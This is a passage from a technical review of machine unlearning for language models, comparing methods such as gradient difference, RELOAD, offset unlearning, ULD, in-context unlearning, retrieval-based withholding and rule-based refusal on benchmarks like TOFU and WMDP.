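| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8 | 88.0 | 43.0 | 4.3 |

Besides the eight methods, the team included a last one, AdaLoRA-L, for comparison. It edits selected layers to make the model produce the new function. It did this very well but ruined the model for most other programming. Training on random wrong answers did even more damage.

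Liu, He and colleagues conclude that gradient difference gave the best overall balance. This seems to conflict with the TOFU results, where NPO with a retain term did far better than gradient difference. But Liu, He and colleagues mention no retain data in their description of NPO, so gradient difference may have done well as much because of the retain set as because of its forget term. The two benchmarks also measure different things. TOFU compares a model with a retrained reference, while the coding study counts which functions appear in the output. The low percentages in the coding study are therefore evidence that the old functions are suppressed, but those functions may still be in the weights.

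The forgetting carried over to new code. On the held-back examples, gradient difference reduced the old functions to 5.1% of completions, about the same as on the training examples. The rate varied widely between libraries. Old functions still appeared in 21.2% of held-back completions for SciPy, a scientific library, but in only 2.4% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

Old functions also persisted more often if their library had retired them after the model's training data ended. StarCoder2, another of the three models, still used these functions in 16.0% of completions, against 3.5% for functions retired earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. The team suggests that when a retirement came before the cutoff, the training data already included code from programmers moving to the replacement. That is plausible, but the comparison included only three functions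 retired after the cutoff for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder.

On a single workstation graphics card, gradient difference took 8.3 hours on average and gradient ascent took 4.0. A small company with a downloaded model of this size could run either.

### Weights without the training data

Open-weight holders can use the coding study's method without the owner's help because it doesn't require the models' training data. The team built the forget set from public code and took the retain set from the models' own completions. For each piece of code, they kept a completion that used the most common function other than the old one.

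For a private fact, the missing training data is a bigger obstacle. A company serving a downloaded model can write questions about Ingrid's address, but it can't search the training data for other pages that mention it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning methods struggled without all the relevant training data, and say that their own method overcomes the problem. The company also can't count how often the address appeared in the data, so it can't predict how hard the address will be to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues could study frequency in OLMo only because its developers had published its training data.

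The company can check whether the address has stopped appearing, but without a retrained model for comparison, it doesn't know what a model that never saw the address would say. As in TOFU, it could teach invented facts to one copy of the model, make that copy unlearn them, and compare the result with a copy that never learned them. That would test the method, but it wouldn't show whether this address is gone.

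Some methods need no forget set, which might seem to solve the problem. Newatia and colleagues developed one, RELOAD, for an owner in a different difficulty. The owner has promised to erase somebody's record, but most unlearning methods need that record, so the owner keeps it until the next round of unlearning, perhaps for months. With RELOAD the owner can erase it at once. At the end of training, the owner saves the gradient of the total loss over all the data. Since the total loss is a sum over examples, the gradient for the erased data follows by subtraction:

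$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(D_f)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(D)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(D_r)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent with this result. It then scores each weight $\theta_k$, using a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$KV_k=\frac{|\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal L(D_f)|+\epsilon}{|\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal L(D)|+\epsilon}$$

A low score suggests that the weight fits the erased data especially well, so RELOAD resets the lowest-scoring weights to fresh starting values. Finally, it trains the model on retain data to repair the damage.

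On the 1% TOFU task, RELOAD had a forget quality of 0.40 and raised model utility by 0.07. It took eight minutes on one graphics card with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights. A method that doesn't change the weights had the best forget quality in the same comparison, 0.99. On the 5% and 10% tasks, RELOAD made the model forget the authors but failed to restore its utility. The team attributed this to using at most 195 retain examples.

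RELOAD offers little benefit to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. It requires a saved gradient, which has one number for every weight, and the data needed to compute the gradient that it subtracts. Normally only the model's owner has these, since a download usually includes neither. RELOAD does remove the need to keep a forget set, but the holder can often write one themselves.

### Unlearning through hosted fine-tuning

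A hosted fine-tuning service lowers the ordinary training loss on whatever prompts and answers the customer uploads. That is enough for refusal training with a retain term. Suppose the file has $n_f$ questions about the unwanted topic, each with the answer "I don't know", and $n_r$ ordinary questions with good answers. If every example counts equally, the average loss over the file is

$$\frac{n_f}{n_f+n_r}\left(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{refuse}}+\frac{n_r}{n_f}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}\right)$$

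This is the combined objective with $\lambda=n_r/n_f$, so a customer who uploads 100 refusals and 300 ordinary examples has set $\lambda$ to 3.

A customer can't use the other methods on such a service, because gradient ascent needs the opposite sign on the loss, NPO needs its own loss, and RMU needs the activations. If a service also accepts pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the customer could use DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Liu, He and colleagues tested this version of DPO as one of eight methods. It reduced the old functions in Qwen2.5-Coder's completions from 33.5% to 10.7%, and the model still solved 47.0% of the general programming tasks. They ran it on their own hardware, and a provider's service might use different settings.

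A customer who trains a model to refuse can expect to suppress the information without removing it. Krishnan and colleagues used this method to teach models to answer "I don't know", but the models could still complete almost every biography. A chatbot fine-tuned this way might refuse a question about Ingrid's address, yet still give the address when prompted with the first line of the club's membership list. Uploading false answers instead of refusals would be risky, because training on random answers wrecked the coding models.

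The customer also has to send the provider the questions it wants the model to refuse, and can check the result only through the model's outputs. For most deployers, hosted fine-tuning is closer to building in an instruction to refuse than to removing the knowledge.

Li and colleagues mention fine-tuning services mainly as a danger, because a customer can also use them to put hazardous knowledge back into a model. They suggest that a provider could apply unlearning both before and after a customer's fine-tuning.

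### When the user supplies the forgotten fact

Ingrid may not want strangers to get her address from a chatbot, but she may still want the chatbot to print it on a parcel label when she types it in. A model with edited weights may fail to do this, though a model retrained without the address could easily copy it from the prompt like any other text.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this on TOFU with two open models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. They used six unlearning methods to make the models forget 5% of TOFU's authors. They then asked direct questions about those authors, which the models should fail, and contextual questions with the right answer in the prompt, which the models should get right. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

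All six methods made the models worse at contextual questions. After RMU, Gemma scored 0.00 and Qwen 0.05. In one example, the prompt stated that an invented author, Hina Ameen, grew up in Karachi. After NPO, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced repeated fragments. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted token probabilities for the forget set instead of penalising the old answers, did less damage, but the models could still answer more direct questions correctly.

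The team traces the failure to the forget term, which penalises the unwanted content whatever its source. This makes the model less likely to produce Karachi from memory, but also less likely to copy it from the prompt. Standard tests don't detect this because they contain only direct questions.

Their repair adds a third term to the objective. For each forgotten fact, they take a question $q$ and a passage $c$ that contains the answer, and penalise the edited model for departing from the original model's output when both are in the prompt:

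$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}+\lambda_c\,\mathbb E_{(q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The forget term still applies when the question comes alone. The team tried the repair on three of the methods:

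| Method and model | Direct questions, before → after repair (lower is better) | Contextual questions, before → after repair (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, Gemma | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| NPO, Qwen | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| RMU, Gemma | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| RMU, Qwen | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| UNDIAL, Gemma | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

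The repair barely changed model utility, but models edited with NPO retained slightly more of the information they were meant to forget. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that an operator under strict removal duties might put forgetting first. Scores on contextual questions were lower when the answer was in a long, noisy passage or next to contradictory statements, but the repaired models still did substantially better than the unrepaired ones. The team only tested models with eight billion weights or fewer.

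Whoever edits the weights has to add this term, because a user can't make up for its absence with a better prompt. In one test on Gemma after ordinary RMU, the prompt supplied the missing name word for word, then in a paraphrase, then as clues that the model had to combine. The model produced nonsense each time, while the version with the extra term gave the right name in all three cases.

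## Correcting the model's token probabilities from outside

The weights affect an answer only through the logits, so an operator who can read the logits before the software picks a token can correct them without changing the weights. Offset unlearning and unlearning from logit difference (ULD) both use smaller models to do this.

### Offset unlearning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with a large target model $M$ and two identical copies of a smaller model. They freeze one copy, $M_o$, and train the other, $M_o'$, to forget. They assume that the change in the small model's logits approximates the change the large model needs, so they add it to the large model's logits at every token:

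$$\ell_e=\ell_M+\alpha\,(\ell_{M_o'}-\ell_{M_o})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Before training, the two copies produce identical outputs, so the combined model's outputs are the same as $M$'s.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, which gives the formula a second form, known as a product of experts:

$$P_e(y)\;\propto\;P_M(y)\left(\frac{P_{M_o'}(y)}{P_{M_o}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

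The method multiplies each token's probability under $M$ by the ratio of the two copies' probabilities for that token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On an unrelated question, the two copies should still agree, so the ratio stays near 1 and $M$ answers as before.

Suppose $M$ has two candidate tokens, Ingrid's house number with a logit of 2 and some other number with a logit of 0. The house number has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. After training, $M_o'$ gives the house number a logit 3 lower than $M_o$ does and gives the other number the same logit. With $\alpha=1$, the offset of −3 lowers the house number's logit in $M$ to −1 and its probability to 0.27. With $\alpha=0.5$ the probability would be 0.62, and with $\alpha=2$ it would be 0.02.

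The training loop has four steps:

1. Run $M$ and $M_o$ once over the training texts and save their logits, which never change.
2. Run $M_o'$ on a batch of texts and combine its logits with the saved ones.
3. Compute an unlearning loss, such as that of gradient ascent, on the combined probabilities $P_e$.
4. Adjust the weights of $M_o'$ to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2.

The gradient never has to pass through $M$, which is why its logits are enough.

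Huang and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ after training. In one example, Hina Ameen, the invented author from Karachi, writes about geology. At $\alpha=0.2$ the combined model gave the original answer word for word, and at 0.5 it still named geology. At 1, the value used in training, it wrote fluently that she works in mythology, and at 5 it produced gibberish. The large model evidently still holds the fact, so offset unlearning suppresses information without removing it.

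### Subtracting an assistant's logits

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, introduced ULD, which uses one helper, called the assistant. They train it to do the opposite of unlearning: it should memorise the forget set and know nothing else. They then subtract its logits $\ell_a$ from the target's:

$$\ell_u=\ell_M-\alpha\,\ell_a$$

If the assistant gives Ingrid's house number a logit of 3 and the other number a logit of 0, then with $\alpha=1$ the probability of her house number is 0.27, as in the offset example. On a question about someone else, the assistant should give every token the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit changes no probability, so the target model's answer stays the same.

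The assistant's training loss has one term for each goal:

$$\mathcal L_a=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[-\log P_a(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathrm{CE}(U,P_a(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The second term is smallest when the assistant's predictions are also uniform. Both terms have a lower bound, so ULD avoids the runaway training of gradient ascent. Ji and colleagues argue that ULD also depends less on the retain set, because an edited model can lose any knowledge the retain set doesn't cover, whereas the assistant isn't supposed to have that knowledge at all.

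ULD builds its assistant model from the target model's output layer and the first 8 of its 32 layers, freezes all of these, and trains fewer than 20 million added weights. On TOFU, ULD's forget quality was 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 when forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the fictional authors. Model utility stayed at its original 0.62, and training was more than three times as fast as with NPO.

These results depend heavily on how the data was prepared. The material the assistant should memorise included paraphrases of the forget set, and the material it should not know included false versions of the same facts. Without either addition, forget quality on the 10% task fell from 0.52 to 0.0000001 and utility fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

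### Offset unlearning against direct fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues tested their method on the 5% TOFU task, with a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model as the target and two copies of the seven-billion-weight version as helpers. They compared the method with applying the same unlearning objective directly to the large model. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the learning rate until each method's ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was about 38.9, the score of a retrained model. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording reappears in the model's answer.

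The table shows ROUGE scores on questions the model should still answer. "KL minimisation" is gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original output, and "relabelling" is refusal training.

| Objective | Invented authors to keep, direct → offset | Real authors, direct → offset | World facts, direct → offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 51.2 → 41.0 | 52.3 → 75.0 | 80.2 → 82.1 |
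| Gradient difference | 56.8 → 53.4 | 61.4 → 60.6 | 80.4 → 83.2 |
| KL minimisation | 53.0 → 46.1 | 55.8 → 80.4 | 83.3 → 84.9 |
| Relabelling | 85.0 → 72.4 | 82.5 → 78.7 | 87.7 → 86.9 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 96.3, 85.2 and 87.7 on these three sets. On the invented authors it was meant to remember, offset unlearning scored lower than direct fine-tuning with every objective. These authors resemble the forgotten ones most closely, so a correction learned on one group easily affects the other. On real authors, offset unlearning scored much higher with gradient ascent and KL minimisation and slightly lower with the other two objectives. It also scored higher in 12 of 16 comparisons on general reasoning tests, though mostly by less than 2 points.

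After relabelling, the model still gave the original answers about forgotten authors a probability above 90%, even though relabelling looks best in the table. After gradient ascent with the offset, this probability was 15.2%, the same as for the retrained model.

### Two less favourable tests

Ji and colleagues compared ULD with offset unlearning, which they ran with three objectives. On the 10% TOFU task, offset unlearning reduced utility from 0.62 to between 0.02 and 0.48, and its forget quality never exceeded 0.00004.

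In *CBD* (June 2026), Xie, Lin and colleagues tested both methods against their own, which routes suspicious questions to a different model. They report utility on a scale of 0 to 100. The target model was the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on TOFU and Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model, on WMDP.

| Model | TOFU utility, 1% task | TOFU utility, 5% task | TOFU utility, 10% task | WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
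|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 75.37 | 75.37 | 75.37 | 50.95 | 59.01 |
| Offset unlearning | 37.89 | 35.06 | 35.18 | 50.63 | 58.20 |
| ULD | 76.08 | 64.44 | 62.46 | 49.35 | 58.96 |

On the smallest task, ULD had the best trade-off between forgetting and utility of all the methods compared. But both methods had almost no effect on WMDP, and the unlearned models scored slightly higher on the biology questions than the original model.

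Part of the disagreement over offset unlearning comes from what each team compared it with. Huang and colleagues compared it with direct fine-tuning, which does a lot of damage itself. Xie and colleagues measure model utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores, all of which appear in Huang and colleagues' tables. Calculated from those tables, utility falls from about 62 before unlearning to 49 after gradient ascent with the offset, and to 33 after direct gradient ascent. So offset unlearning reduced utility even in the experiments that favoured it. The two teams scale some of the scores differently, but the fall from 75 to 35 that Xie and colleagues report is still much larger.

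Tuning may explain some of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method, while Xie and colleagues list a single rate on TOFU for all methods that don't change the target model's weights. Xie and colleagues also used a smaller target model, and a correction from a weaker pair of helper models may transfer less well.

Xie and colleagues also print the offset as $\ell_{M_o}-\ell_{M_o'}$, the reverse of the original formula. This may be a misprint, and it would do no harm if they trained the combined model with the same formula, because training would push $M_o'$ the opposite way. But if they trained $M_o'$ to forget on its own, a reversed offset would make the answers it had forgotten more likely and the others less likely. The results on the 10% task are roughly what such an error would produce: right answers had an average probability of 75% for forgotten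 authors and only 10% for authors to keep. But ROUGE on the forgotten authors fell from 92 to 27, which fits less well. A sign error in 2026 also couldn't explain the poor results that Ji and colleagues had in 2024.

Differences in the prepared data are the most likely explanation for ULD's conflicting results on TOFU. Xie and colleagues, who ran the later test, may have left out data the method needs, since they mention using false answers only for measurement. Their ULD scored 18.7 in ROUGE on forgotten authors and 35.8 on authors to keep. Those scores are closer to the 13.7 and 34.1 that Ji and colleagues got without both additions to the data than to the 42.4 and 86.4 they got with the full method.

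WMDP is harder for both methods, largely regardless of tuning, because the helper has to identify the correct answer to reduce accuracy. The model answers with one of four letters, and lowering all four logits equally changes nothing, so the helper must lower the correct letter's logit relative to the others. A small model can memorise facts about 20 invented authors, but it can't easily learn enough virology to identify the correct answer to a question it hasn't seen. If this is right, correcting logits suits a short list of facts, such as Ingrid's address, better than a whole field of knowledge.

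Each of the three teams tested its own method and found that it did well. An independent comparison, with each method tuned as its inventors recommend, would be stronger evidence than any of these results.

### Who can get the logits

Huang and colleagues' method is grey-box by the definitions used here, and Xie and colleagues also classify it that way. Huang and colleagues call it black-box, including in the 2025 journal version, because it doesn't change the target's weights. The operator needs the target's logits, both in training and for every token of every later answer. The operator also needs the weights of the small model, which must have the same vocabulary as the target so that the logits can be added token by token.

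ULD as published needs even more access, because the operator has to copy a quarter of the target's layers into the assistant, though the target's own weights don't change. A separate small model with the same vocabulary could serve as the assistant instead, but Ji and colleagues consider that too expensive in most cases.

A deployer could in principle run offset unlearning through an API that returns log probabilities instead of logits, but would need them for the whole vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of tokens. Log probabilities would work because each one is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the output of softmax. OpenAI's API, however, returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. A deployer could correct just those 20, which might be enough for a short factual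 answer, but this would only approximate the method that Huang and colleagues tested.

OpenAI's newer models give less access to log probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and could get the log probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. One developer later got all 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. According to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for programs that call language models, GPT-6 and later models don't support log probabilities, and Anthropic's compatibility layer for Claude doesn't return them either.

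Deployers also can't correct the intermediate tokens that OpenAI's reasoning models generate before answering, because OpenAI doesn't show those tokens to API customers. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn this step off.

OpenAI's API reference also describes a setting that adds a fixed number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, on models that support it. A deployer could use it to ban Ingrid's house number without seeing any logits. But the ban would apply throughout the reply, so the chatbot couldn't use the same number in a price or a date either. An offset, by contrast, changes from token to token, so to imitate one, the deployer would have to request one token at a time and compute new corrections before each request.

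In practice, the people who can run offset unlearning on a current model are mostly those with its weights, either the owner or someone who has downloaded an open model. They could also edit the weights directly, so they need another reason to prefer an offset. Huang and colleagues suggest convenience, since an owner could keep one large model and a pool of small ones, and combine them differently for different customers. A deployer that can't get the logits could still benefit if the owner applied the correction on its own servers.

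This convenience requires extra computation whenever the model runs. In the setup of Huang and colleagues, every token requires one pass through 13 billion weights and two through seven billion, which roughly doubles the computation. ULD adds only about a sixth to the size of a seven-billion-weight model.

### What the operator still has to store

Huang and colleagues claim that their offset method protects privacy better than in-context unlearning, which requires the operator to keep a growing list of sensitive examples to put in prompts. With an offset, the operator can delete the forget set after training, because answering later questions requires only the three models.

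The claim is correct about the forget set. But if a company used an offset to hide Ingrid's address, the address would still be in the target model's weights, and anyone who ran that model without the helper models could get it.

With ULD, the company would create another copy of the information it was asked to remove, because the assistant model works only if it has memorised the forget set. To handle a request to forget Ingrid's address, the company would train a second model to memorise it. The company would then have to protect that model as carefully as a written list of the addresses in the forget set.

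## Instructions, examples and retrieved text in the prompt

A deployer that can't get a model's logits can still add text to the prompt. The text can be examples, an instruction, or a passage that software looks up when a question involves the unwanted topic. All of these methods suppress information without removing it from the model, as the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes.

### Examples with changed answers

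Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, who introduced in-context unlearning in *In-Context Unlearning*, worked mainly with models that classify text. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a language model to label film reviews as positive or negative. A reviewer then asks the developer to delete her review, which the training data labels positive. For every later query, the operator builds a prompt in three steps:

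1. Write out her review with a different label, here "negative". If several people have asked for deletion, do this for each review.
2. Add two, four or six other reviews from the training data with their correct labels.
3. Add the review that the model should now classify, and take the most probable next token as its answer.

Training on her review made the model more confident about that review's label. A contrary label in the prompt lowers that confidence, ideally to the level of a model that never saw the review. The correctly labelled examples keep it from falling too far. With only two of them, a test for traces of the deleted review scored 0.67, which is worse than the 0.58 it scored without any unlearning (0.5 is chance). Four or six examples worked better. Changing the label of a different review, or repeating the deleted review with its correct label, was less effective than changing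 the deleted review's label.

For question answering, the operator replaces the right answer with a random answer from the dataset. With a request like Ingrid's, the prompt might pair the question of where she lives with another club member's address, and the chatbot might then send a stranger to that person's door. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, also object to the method because it makes a model give wrong answers, which they don't count as forgetting.

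### LiRA-Forget and what it found

To check whether a prompted model behaves like a retrained one, Pawelczyk and his co-authors adapted a membership test, a tool from privacy research that guesses whether a model trained on a given example. Their version, LiRA-Forget, uses the model's loss on the deleted examples and calculates which of two kinds of model was more likely to produce it:

$$\hat\Lambda=\frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f}p_U\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f}p_R\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}$$

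Here $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the loss of model $f$ on a deleted example, $p_U$ is the distribution of that loss among models that trained on the forget set and then unlearned it, and $p_R$ is the distribution among models that never trained on it. To estimate both distributions, the team trained ten models on random subsets of the data, so that only some had seen the forget set. It applied the unlearning method to those models, then fitted a normal curve to the scores of each group.

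A high ratio suggests an unlearned model. The tester sets the cut-off so that the test wrongly flags 1% of the models that never saw the data, then measures the share of unlearned models it correctly flags. If that share is also 1%, the test is no better than guessing, which is the best possible result for the unlearning method.

LiRA-Forget compares outputs on the deleted examples, so it tests only the weak definition of unlearning, and only on those examples. With ten models divided between two groups, each curve depends on a handful of values, so the estimates are rough. The test also requires token probabilities and the ability to train models, so a deployer with a text-only API can use in-context unlearning but can't run LiRA-Forget to check whether it worked.

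The paper's main experiments used the 1.1-billion-weight version of Bloom, an open model. In-context unlearning was harder to detect than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent was a weak baseline, though. It had no retain term, and with five or ten deletions its results were worse than doing nothing. It preserved accuracy better than in-context unlearning with few deletions, but at 20 its accuracy dropped sharply, while in-context unlearning's stayed about the same.

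The team also tried SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions:

| Deleted examples | Detection rate at 1% false positives, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0241 → 0.0183 | 72.0% → 68.7% |
| 10 | 0.0247 → 0.0140 | 72.2% → 60.3% |

Guessing would give a detection rate of 0.01, so with ten deletions the prompt removed almost three quarters of the detectable difference. But the difference was already small, and the prompt lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. This loss affects every user, because the examples go into every prompt.

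All these models were open, and the team had fine-tuned them on 25,000 examples from each dataset. It simulated API-only access by not changing the weights during unlearning, but it could still draw examples from the training data. A real deployer would have to write its own correctly labelled examples and might not know how the deleted ones appeared in the training data. The prompt also grows with every deletion, and Pawelczyk and his co-authors consider large deletion requests infeasible with the current design. They also leave open whether the method works for free-form text, which chatbots mostly produce.

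### A plain instruction

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried a much simpler method in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, telling models to answer as if they had never known about the Harry Potter books and not to mention having unlearned anything. They then asked the models 300 questions about the books, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 for how much familiarity with the books it showed.

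The instruction halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B. Earlier researchers had lowered the score further by fine-tuning the same model for 20 steps. The instruction had more effect on more capable models. With the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than Llama-2-7B did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored lower than every version of Llama 2, including the fine-tuned ones. Thaker and colleagues caution that comparing a prompted large model with a fine-tuned small one isn't entirely fair.

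They also measured what the instruction did to Llama-2-7B on unrelated multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Untouched model | After 120 steps of fine-tuning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.455 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.189 |

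In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely of four endings to a short description, so guessing would score about 0.25. Forgetting Harry Potter can't explain a score below that. Thaker and colleagues suggest the model is very sensitive to a question's wording. Newer models may be less affected by an irrelevant instruction, but deployers should test their own prompts on ordinary questions as well as forbidden ones.

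On TOFU, a one-line instruction to forget the invented authors didn't change the answers at all. The model, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU's questions, usually recited the training answers word for word. Perhaps the fine-tuning had taught it to recite them whatever else was in the prompt. Thaker and colleagues switched to filters for this benchmark.

The difference between the two results supports Peng and colleagues' remark that unlearning prompts often suit one scenario and may not generalise to others. Ingrid's address, which the model learned from a single web page, is unlike both a famous series of novels and a set of answers taught by fine-tuning.

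### Retrieved text

If a deployer writes a separate instruction for every deletion request, its system prompt soon becomes unwieldy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can add only the instructions relevant to each question. A RAG system searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. Businesses mostly use RAG to supply missing facts. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use it to make a model withhold information it has already learned.

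Each entry in the store has two parts: a description of the forbidden topic, which lets the search find the entry, and an instruction to keep the topic confidential. For a broad topic such as Harry Potter, the target model, which is supposed to forget the topic, writes a description covering five aspects of it, and GPT-4o writes the instruction. The software then checks that the target model refuses to discuss the topic. If it doesn't, GPT-4o writes another instruction. To hide a particular training record, the operator uses the record itself as the description.

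The entry needs both the description and the instruction. With the description alone, the search found the right entry 98.6% of the time, but the model withheld the information in only 5.2% of cases, since the entry contained the facts but no instruction to hide them. With the instruction alone, the search found the entry only 19.4% of the time. With both, the success rate was 99.1%.

The main test covered 100 Wikipedia topics, with five questions on each. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 99.2% on GPT-4o and 99.5% on Gemini, with an average of 99.3%. They had no access to either model's weights. They judged success by showing GPT-4o the topic, the question, and the target model's answers before and after unlearning, and asking whether the second answer achieved the goal of forgetting.

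By this standard, a refusal counts as a success, which is reasonable for suppression. But a model that declines to discuss Harry Potter for copyright reasons doesn't behave like one that was never trained on text about him. GPT-4o also wrote the confidentiality instructions, searched the store and judged the answers, while being one of the two models tested. A human check on a sample of its verdicts would make the figure more convincing.

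In the same test, in-context unlearning succeeded only 5.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 4.6% on Gemini. The test put the method at a disadvantage, because the examples in its prompts were deliberately different from the test questions, and Pawelczyk and his co-authors designed the method to hide particular examples. The results still suggest that a few question-and-answer pairs can't suppress a whole topic.

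The retrieval method also worked when GPT-4o reworded the questions, with success rates of at least 97.1% on the three models tested. In a separate trial using a DeepSeek model with RAGFlow, an open-source retrieval system, the rate was 95.3%. Adding a topic took about 13 seconds. On Llama-2-7B, scores on general tests hardly changed, because unrelated questions don't bring up the entries.

A deployer with a document store should first find out where the unwanted answer comes from. If Ingrid's address is in a club handbook in the store, the deployer can delete the handbook. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the deployer must also update the search index and any stored copies, or the text may still turn up. The survey also says that deleting external text doesn't remove what the weights contain. If the model learned the address in training, it can still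 give it after the handbook is gone, and the deployer has to add an entry to the store instead.

### Refusal rules

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) addresses deletion requests that keep arriving. Its system turns the examples to be forgotten into short rules in plain English instead of storing the examples themselves.

For each new unlearning request, the software converts every example in the forget set into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. It groups the embeddings into clusters and records the centre of each. A language model reads some examples from each cluster and writes one rule describing what they have in common. One rule, for example, covers requests for detailed instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological agents. The operator then discards the examples and keeps only the rules and cluster centres.

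When a user asks a question, the software computes its embedding $e_q$ and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centres:

$$d(q)=\frac1k\sum_{c\in N_k(e_q)}\big(1-\langle e_q,c\rangle\big)$$

$N_k(e_q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest centres, and the inner product $\langle e_q,c\rangle$ is larger when the question is closer in meaning to the cluster. Pan and Wang used $k=1$ in their main experiments. If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the software takes the rules of the three nearest clusters and has a language model decide whether any of them applies. A harmless question can be close to a forbidden one, and this second check reduced wrongful refusals on MMLU from 5.0% to 3.1%.

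The operator can run the check as a separate filter or put the rules in the system prompt. In the second case, the model writes a verdict and also answers as if there were no rules. The software then replaces the answer with a refusal if a rule applies. The model may therefore still write the unwanted information, and only the software stops it from reaching the user.

Pan and Wang compared the system-prompt version with methods that change the weights. They made Qwen3-14B, an open model, forget the three fields of WMDP one after another. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For WMDP, the target is about 25, the accuracy expected from guessing.

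| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| ICCU, rules in the system prompt | 28.9 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 73.3 |

NPO ruined the model's general knowledge, while ICCU lowered it by less than 2 points. However, the test favors ICCU in two ways. First, with ICCU, the model refused 91.1% of the biology questions, so its accuracy could not have been above 8.9% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The reported 28.9% makes sense only if refusals were scored about the same as guesses. Second, and more importantly, the clusters and rules came from the WMDP questions themselves, so the results are good evidence that the rules cover questions the operator already has, but weaker evidence that they cover new questions in the same field.

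In TOFU's 10% task, the filter version refused 94.0% of reworded questions about forgotten authors and 94.5% of questions translated into Russian, which suggests that its refusals don't depend heavily on exact wording. The researchers also submitted a series of 20 requests, each covering five authors, which produced 400 rules. Refusal rates for earlier requests changed by no more than 2 percentage points as new rules were added, and the system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of questions about other authors. If somebody withdraws a request, the operator can delete its rules, whereas undoing one of many successive changes to the weights is much harder.

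### Forget instructions that the owner trains

A model may ignore an instruction to forget, as the TOFU test showed. Takashiro and colleagues trained models to obey such instructions. The prompt writer puts the information to be forgotten between a pair of special markers that they introduced. This method is part white-box and part black-box, because someone with the weights trains the model once, and anyone who can write the prompt can then choose what it should withhold.

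The training data pairs each question with a marked word. If the marked word is "Paris" and the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should answer "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should answer "Paris". With $u_i$ for the marked information, $q_i$ for the question and $r_i$ for the correct answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i\in F}\log P_\theta(\text{"forgot"}\mid u_i,q_i)-\sum_{i\in R}\log P_\theta(r_i\mid u_i,q_i)$$

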